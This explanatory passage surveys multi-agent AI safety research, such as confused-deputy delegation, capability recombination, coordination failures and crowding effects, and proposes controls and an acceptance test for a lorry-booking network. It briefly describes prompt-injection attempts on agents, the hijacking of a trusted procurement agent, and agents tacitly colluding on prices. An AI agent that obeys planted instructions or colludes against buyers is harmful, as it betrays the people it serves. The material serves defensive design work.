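Suppose the operator hides each chain's bids from the other chains to break the price truce. A's planner can read A's bids and send messages to A's scheduling agent, which can post notes on the shared booking board. A's bids could therefore reach the board, where B's agent can read them. The operator could prevent this by replacing the notes with fixed fields for loads and times.

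The procedure can find only combinations that follow from written rules, and it shows which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier capabilities at once. So combinations are common in ordinary work, but this figure doesn't measure how often they are harmful.

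A list of approved agents can't fully solve the problem either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose agents A1 and A2 each supply the first half of a program, and B1 and B2 each supply a second half. A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, but A1 and B1 together produce something dangerous. A list that allows every safe pair must include all four agents, so it also allows A1 with B1. The operator could block that pair by leaving A1 off the list, but this would also block the safe pairing of A1 with B2.

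Monitoring many agents would be much like monitoring one if the monitor could read every agent's context. But as the same paper notes, the agents may belong to different parties with their own safety measures. The four chains would be very unlikely to let one monitor read all their private records. The operator can at least monitor what passes through its own booking system.

### How delegation puts capabilities back together

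Separated capabilities can recombine when one agent asks another to act for it. In one version of this, which security engineers call the confused deputy, an agent without a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent carries out the request without checking who authorised it. Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to this, because developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

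The Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give a hypothetical example in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company gives its procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and payments, and other agents come to trust whatever it does. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

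One remedy is to pass on less authority at each step. If A's planner may spend $20,000 and asks the sender to order strawberries, the sender should receive permission for that order only. Another is to check the permission again just before the agent acts. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers and corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it signs a deal for more than the company now allows. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents should never change their own permissions, and that every delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

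### Division creates work for cooperative skill

Recombination is one of four risks that Hyland and colleagues see in their own design, along with leaks, collusion and coordination failures. A boundary can fail through a leak, but also when a checker approves work it isn't competent to judge. Collusion is more serious if the agents share goals, training data or ways of communicating. Coordination can fail because a designer leaves out a necessary step, has two agents do the same work, or sends a subtask to an agent that is bad at it.

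Hyland and colleagues also warn that an agent with little foresight may make disastrous choices on a long task, and that narrow specialists may fail when conditions change. They want each agent to have the skill to recognise when a task is beyond it.

The limits that make the design safe can directly cause coordination failures. Suppose a farm emails A that it can deliver strawberries on Friday, but only in a refrigerated lorry with padded racks. The narrow form that kept out a malicious instruction has no field for racks, so the planner doesn't receive that detail and the sender books an ordinary lorry. A single agent that read the whole email could have avoided the mistake. A could add a field for special equipment, but it won't foresee every such detail, so the reader also needs a way to ask a person about an email that doesn't fit the form.

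Two small experiments by Altmann and colleagues show how agents that ignore one another can fail even when their goals don't conflict. In one, two agents have to collect coins on a grid in as few steps as possible. If both head for the same coin, the closer agent gets there first, and the other then follows it from coin to coin without collecting anything. In the other, two agents start at equal distances from a doorway that both have to pass through. They arrive together and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps.

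The researchers solved both problems without removing any of the agents' abilities. In the coin game, they changed how learning agents measured distance, so that a coin seemed further away if the other agent was in the way. For agents that planned with a fixed method, they changed the weights of different routes. Each change saved at least four steps on average. At the doorway, the learning agents succeeded in an average of 13 steps once one of them had to make a short detour first. The researchers already knew the causes of these toy problems, but the results show that more information or better incentives can remove an emergent failure.

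Dividing the work also makes the group depend more on each agent's ability to inform its partners. Reid and colleagues report that about a third of the failures in Cemri and colleagues' study came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. Reid and colleagues also cite a study in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the work. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

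### What official guidance recommends

Reid and colleagues give the Australian government a range of controls to choose from, because the right choice depends on what could go wrong and how much each control costs. The table sorts some of these controls by what they change.

| What changes | Controls |
|---|---|
| What each agent may see or do | As few tools and permissions as possible; separate context for each partner; human approval for large or irreversible deals; automatic shutdown after a set time |
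| How agents affect one another | Monitored channels only; less authority at each delegation; quotas on shared resources; delays before trades take effect; automatic pauses when many agents act in unison |
| How well agents coordinate | Forms instead of free text; shared definitions; asking instead of guessing; binding commitments; reputation records; joint tests |

Forms both limit a connection and improve coordination, and Reid and colleagues rank them among the most useful technical measures. In their example, a contractor asks a company assistant for a flight to Sydney. If the assistant passes the request on as free text, the booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the assistant has to fill in a form, the booking agent sees that the airport and class fields are blank and asks about them. But two firms can both fill in "deadline"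 and mean different things, as the purchasing agents did with the lorry times, so they also need shared definitions.

A chain that limits only its own agent may lose out to the others, as A would without the "urgent" button. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared system, rather than each firm, to enforce quotas on shared resources.

The five countries' security agencies give more restrictive guidance, which CISA (2026), the American agency, announced on 1 May. They advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them unrestricted access. They recommend giving agents separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting. They also recommend isolating high-risk agents from the rest and preventing agents from altering the logs. They advise organisations to start agents with few permissions and add more only as tests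 show that this is safe.

The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. If the approving agents are copies of one model, three approvals may be worth little more than one, because the copies can share blind spots.

### Do limits prevent emergent harm?

The evidence for these limits is strongest for ordinary security failures, in which an attacker or a faulty agent misuses a permission. No experiment is needed to show that an agent that can't send messages can't leak data in one. The threat is also real. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for the agents reading it. A sensible precaution is to let an agent read such posts only if it has no power to act.

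Emergent harm can arise without an attacker and without any agent exceeding its permissions. There is much less evidence that limits prevent this kind of harm. Hyland and colleagues make their case by argument rather than experiment. They say it is still an open problem to compare divided systems fairly with single broad ones, using the same tasks and resources. Evidence from real use is also scarce. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected their agents on purpose, and organisations seldom publish their failures.

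The pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues are more direct evidence. Hiding a rival's past prices from one agent brought prices closer to the competitive level, because the agents had been coordinating at buyers' expense. In the grid experiments, the agents coordinated poorly, and cutting off more information would probably have made their coordination worse. An operator therefore needs to know whether its agents are coordinating too well or too badly before it restricts a connection.

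Dividing a task among agents can also reduce performance, as it did for CooperBench's coding agents and in Davidson and colleagues' mazes. Hyland and colleagues accept that coordinating specialists can use more resources than specialization saves. They recommend a single agent for work that depends on one shared context or a long chain of reasoning, and several agents for work with parallel parts or distinct roles. Human approval also takes time. Reid and colleagues add that companies often restrict agents tightly to pass a risk assessment, which narrows the agents' range of uses.

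No general figure exists for these costs, so an operator has to estimate them for each task. Suppose dividing A's purchasing agent lowers the chance that an order leaks A's highest prices from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but one extra order in ten then needs correcting, which costs $5. Dividing the agent therefore costs $0.50 per order and prevents 0.0009 leaks per order, so it is worthwhile if a leak costs more than about $560. A leaked price list would probably cost a supermarket far more than that, but a leaked delivery time for tinned soup would not. A could therefore divide the buying from farms among several agents and use a single agent to plan the lorries.

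## Checking the effect on a whole population of agents

Suppose the lorry operator announces that the noon lorry has room for six more loads. If two agents need space, both can book it. If nine agents read the same announcement, all nine may try for the noon lorry. The operator then turns three away, while a smaller lorry with room for two leaves empty. A test with two agents would miss this problem, which arises even though the announcement is true and every agent acts on it sensibly.

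Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, ran much the same experiment with computer servers. Nine agents, each with one job to finish, had a last chance to choose between a server that could take six jobs and one that could take two, without seeing one another's choices. The larger server had just recovered from a failure, and some groups saw a record showing that it worked again. Groups of GPT-6.1 Sol agents completed 2.1 jobs on average without the record. With it, all nine agents chose the larger server, and the average rose to 6.0.

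The record helped, but two places still went unused. Even agents choosing at random would have averaged 7.4 jobs if each had picked the larger server with probability 0.74. None of the five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5, reached that average after seeing the record.

The same remedy can also do harm when capacity changes. When the larger server could take only three jobs, showing GPT-6 Luna agents the record reduced the number of jobs they completed from 4.7 to 3.8. When only six jobs remained and the server could take all six, crowding did no harm.

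### Small tests can mislead

Adding agents to a group can overload the agents in it. When Yadav and colleagues expanded their imaginary company from ten agents to twenty, most models completed more tasks in total, but the share of ready tasks that agents submitted fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini.

A remedy can also work up to a certain population size and then weaken. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested ways of sharing a resource of fixed size in GovSim with 5 to 100 agents. In the paper's own method, each agent divides the sustainable harvest by the number of agents present. This worked as well with 20 agents as with 5 in two of the settings, and with 50 it still preserved the resource for more than half of the run. The other methods had almost collapsed at 50 agents.

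Sometimes a group of agents reaches the opposite result from a single agent. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated agents that meet in pairs and earn points for choosing the same word. With one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Larger groups were also more predictable, and above a certain size every group that agreed chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so no single test size is large enough for every system.

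### Seven agents and too few places

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents competing for a resource with one to six places, such as electric car chargers. In each round, every agent either tries for a place or holds back. If there are enough places, the agents that tried gain a point and the others lose one. If too many try, the resource overloads, and the agents that held back gain the point instead.

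The agents used small, old language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which could run on a cheap device. Each model saw how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Software turned the prediction into a probability that there would be enough places. An agent could follow its model, and try when space seemed likely, or do the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

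1. Each agent tries at random, with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents.
2. The agents have identical models and learn from their scores how far to follow them.
3. The agents have different models, which they always follow.
4. The agents have different models and learn how far to follow them.
5. The agents also sense which others behave like them, and form groups.

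When places were scarce, the level 1 agents caused the fewest overloads. When places were plentiful, levels 4 and 5 did best and almost never overloaded the resource. The advantage switched when there were about half as many places as agents. Johnson therefore recommends that a city with seven electric cars use identical, cheap software if it has two chargers, and different models that learn if it has five.

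With only one place, the level 5 agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their models won 84% of the time. They won mostly by holding back while others caused an overload, rather than by taking the resource from the rest. There was enough room in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least 76 of those 84 percentage points came from holding back, and these agents got little use of the resource despite scoring well.

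### What random choice would achieve

Suppose seven agents compete for two places, and each tries independently with probability 2/7. On average, two agents try in each round. The chances that none, one or two try are:

P(0) = (5/7)⁷ ≈ 0.095

P(1) = 7 × (2/7) × (5/7)⁶ ≈ 0.266

P(2) = 21 × (2/7)² × (5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.319

These add up to about 0.68, so the agents overload the resource in the other 32% of rounds. They also leave at least one place empty in 36% of rounds. A rota that admitted two agents at a time would avoid both problems, so random choice is mainly useful when agents can't agree on a rota or nobody can impose one.

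The calculation assumes that the agents choose independently. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for what happens when they don't. If N agents each try with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of the number that try is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With seven agents, a correlation of only 0.2 more than doubles the variance. In the extreme case, where all seven always make the same choice, they overload the two places in 2/7 of rounds (29%), slightly less often than independent agents do. But each overload involves all seven agents, and both places are empty in every other round. If nobody gets a place during an overload, no agent ever gets one. An operator that counted only overloads would still think the system had improved.

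Ezaki and colleagues tested the effect of correlated choices directly by showing each agent a number without saying what it was for. In some groups of nine, every agent saw the same number, while in others each saw a different one. GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose the larger server about equally often in both cases, but completed 5.1 jobs with a shared number and 7.3 with different ones. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents, the figures were 5.5 and 7.3. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents ignored the numbers and kept crowding the larger server, so the operator can't assume that the simple remedy of giving each agent a different number will work with every model.

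Using several models may also help when agents need to make different choices. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that were rewarded for giving different answers when asked to name something, such as a city or a letter. Copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for pairs of people. Pairs of different models matched less often, but this put them at a disadvantage when the reward was for matching. A mix of models is therefore better for spreading loads across lorries but worse for choosing a common meeting point.

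### Does more intelligence make things worse?

Johnson's title suggests it can, but the comparison with level 1 is unfair. The designer, who knew how many agents and places there were, gave the level 1 agents the right probability of trying instead of leaving them to work it out. The agents at the higher levels knew neither number, although the software used the number of places to interpret their predictions. Part of the difference therefore comes from central planning.

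To see how much this matters, suppose seven agents know nothing and each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to try. The table compares how often they and the level 1 agents would overload the resource.

| Places | Level 1 agents | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse with up to three places and better with four or more, so they produce the same crossover near half the population. They also come close to the 91.5% overload that Johnson found with one place. Johnson's level 5 agents behaved rather like fair coins, in that about three or four of the seven tried in each round, even when more places were available. One likely reason is that their starting dispositions ranged evenly from always following the model to always doing the opposite, which makes the average chance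 of trying about one half if the models agree.

The crossover is therefore weak evidence that intelligence itself does harm. It shows that when agents don't adjust their demand to capacity, they cause trouble if places are scarce and waste places if there are plenty.

The comparison between levels 4 and 5 is fairer because their agents had the same models and information about capacity, and differed only in the ability to form groups. With 15 agents, this ability reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there were 6 places and increased them by 8.9 points when there were 10. Johnson's explanation is that seven agents usually formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. This prevented all seven from trying at once, but also kept the number that tried from rising when there was more room. The result supports Johnson's more modest conclusion that the value of an added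 ability depends on scarcity.

### Larger commercial models

Mori and Johnson told every agent how many agents and places there were, so their experiments partly answer the objection about central planning. With four agents and two places, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by fair coin toss would overload it in 5/16 of rounds, or 31%.

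The agents had the information to choose the right probability, but no reason to. Mori and Johnson told them to maximise their own points, not to avoid overloads. Suppose each agent tries with probability p. Trying wins a point if at most one of the other three tries, and holding back wins a point if all three try. These are equally likely when

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³, so p ≈ 0.65.

If all four agents try at this rate, none can do better in a single round by changing only its own behaviour, and they overload the resource in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it slightly less often. To bring the rate down to 31%, agents would need restraint as well as skill.

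The larger models did worse than the selfish equilibrium, so self-interest alone doesn't explain their result. But Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their 43 runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities they gave the agents and how they added randomness. When three agents using larger models competed for one place, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%, a gap more than three times as large as the one between larger and smaller models.

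The experiments show that capable models can do worse than coin flips even when they know the capacity, but not that greater capability is the reason. Ezaki and colleagues' results also give no simple ranking, since the numbers that helped GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned at medium effort, differed from those that helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which reasoned very little.

Mori and Johnson also found that about a quarter of the 154 agents rarely tried for a place, and their longest waits averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them never got a place in 100 rounds. Agents like these keep overloads down, so the overall result can look good even when a supermarket chain gets no lorry space.

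### Groups of 4 and 64

In a public goods game, each agent has less reason to cooperate when the group is larger. Suppose each player has one unit and the pot doubles. In a group of 4, a player who contributes its unit gets back half of it, so it loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back only 1/32, so it loses almost 0.97. In both groups, everyone ends up with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. Punishing one defector without hurting the others is also harder in the group of 64.

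In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this game and two others. In one, everyone benefits if at least half the group pays into a fund. In the other, players harvest a shared resource, which disappears if they all harvest heavily in the same round. Language models wrote strategies for these games, under instructions either to serve the group or to exploit it. Software then played the strategies, so simulating hundreds of agents took little computation and the researchers could inspect each strategy in advance.

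Some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies in the fund game assumed a rota for who should pay in each round, although the instructions had ruled this out, and punished players that didn't follow it. The results were disastrous once there were 16 or more players. A rota is a good idea only if everyone knows about it, which the lorry operator can ensure by publishing one.

### When users copy what succeeds

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, divided equally among six models and the two kinds of instruction. After each set of games, the 64 users who earned the most kept their choices. The others copied another user's choices, favouring high earners, and one copy in ten changed at random. The simulation ran for up to 200 generations.

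In the public goods and fund games, exploitative instructions won all 100 simulations at both group sizes. In the harvesting game, group-serving instructions won all 100 with groups of 4 and lost all 100 with groups of 64. One reason is that a small group is more likely to contain only group-serving agents by chance. If half the users choose each kind of instruction, this happens in about 1 in 16 groups of 4, but practically never in groups of 64. These groups earn a lot, so other users copy their instructions.

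A revised version of the study uses three models, two of them newer, and a different copying rule. The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved at the end of each version. The revised figures come from a check in which each agent played 16 games per generation.

| Game | February, groups of 4 | February, groups of 64 | Revised, groups of 4 | Revised, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
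| Public goods | 20% | 12% | 63% | 4% |
| Shared fund | 52% | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting | 73% | 5% | 90% | 14% |

The results for small groups changed a good deal between versions, but large groups did badly in both. A system could therefore pass a test with four agents but fail with 64.

Making users quicker to copy success generally reduced the share of group-serving instructions. But in the harvesting game with groups of 4, it increased the total gain because more users chose Gemini, whose selfish agents did fairly well together. An operator should therefore measure what the agents achieve rather than count how many have group-serving instructions.

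The simulation assumes that users can see what others earn and that switching is free. It also has no contracts or communication, and CoopEval's results suggest that contracts can make the same kind of copying favour cooperative models instead. The operator can test whether its proposed contract has this effect by running the simulation with and without it.

### One model advising many players

When many users rely on one model, its developer can affect both sides of an interaction between them. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically in *Who Is Really Playing?*. They assume that each advice provider wants the best total result for its own clients, and that clients always follow the advice. Neither assumption is quite true of today's language models, which mostly try to help one user at a time.

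The prisoner's dilemma from the supermarket example shows how this works. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2, whatever the partner does. If a provider advises a share s of the agents on each side, the partner is also its client with probability s. Telling one more client to cooperate therefore changes the provider's total by

2s − 1

on average, which is a gain if s is more than one half. A provider with 90% of the agents tells them to cooperate, and a rival with the other 10% tells them to defect. The larger provider's clients get 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and the smaller one's get 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

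A dominant provider can therefore make cooperation worthwhile without a contract, but its clients do worse than its rival's. Shaki and colleagues keep each provider's share of the agents fixed. If users could switch, many would leave the larger provider, and once three or more providers each had less than half the agents, all of them would recommend defecting.

A large share is an advantage in other games. If three players choose between two options and the majority splits a prize, the larger of two providers does better because its clients often form the majority. In a third game, ten players each pick a number, and any group of exactly four that pick the same number wins a prize. A provider with four players earns 12.25 per client, compared with about 10 for a provider with five and nothing for a provider with one. The provider with five can form a winning group of four, but its fifth client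 wins nothing, which lowers its average.

Shared advice makes no difference in a single round if each provider advises only one side, for example if one model advises all the chains and another advises all the farms. The lorry operator therefore needs to know which agents use the same model and how often they deal with one another.

### An acceptance test

After finding the cause of a failure and choosing a remedy, the operator should simulate the whole network with and without the remedy before adopting it. Four conditions are worth varying in these simulations.

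| Condition | Settings to try |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | 4, 16 and 64 |
| Lorry places per agent | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 |
| Mix of models | All the same; an even mix; 90% one model and 10% another |
| Switching between agents | None; slow; fast |

The operator should test the number of agents and the number of places per agent separately. If it adds chains but no lorries, both change at once, and it won't know which caused a problem. The operator should also test combinations of conditions, because Johnson found that the effect of one often reversed when another changed. The table gives 81 combinations. To run fewer simulations, the operator can start with only the two most extreme settings of each condition, which gives 16 combinations, or 32 simulations if each is run with and without the remedy. It can then fill in the settings between any two combinations with conflicting results.

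To simulate switching, the operator can let some users copy the highest earners each week and a few try something new. It should also add one agent designed to exploit the remedy, since someone may eventually build one. If that agent earns more than the others, the operator should see how far it spreads when users can copy it.

Every version needs the same information about places and agents, or the test will repeat the problem with Johnson's level 1. Random choice at the right rate and a published rota are useful comparisons. A remedy that does worse than random choice is probably not worth adopting, and one that does worse than a rota is hard to justify if the operator could publish a rota instead.

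The operator should record results for the whole network and for each participant:

- **For the network:** how often too many agents want the same lorry, how many loads are turned away, how much space stays empty, and how much food spoils
- **For each participant:** what each chain and farm earns, how long each chain waits for a place, and how much a chain would gain by switching to a selfish agent

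As in the earlier tests, each setting needs several runs, and the agents' memories have to be as long as they will be in real use.

The operator should decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results. It might require that the remedy reduce spoiled food in every condition the operator expects over the next year, that no chain or farm lose more than 2% of its earnings, and that a selfish newcomer earn no more than the chains it joins.

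A pass applies only to the conditions tested. For example, if four chains compete for two places and each tries half the time, they overload the lorries in 31% of rounds. With eight chains trying at the same rate, this rises to 86%. Reducing the rate to one quarter brings it back to 32%. The operator could therefore approve the rule for four chains, but would have to change the rate before admitting a fifth.
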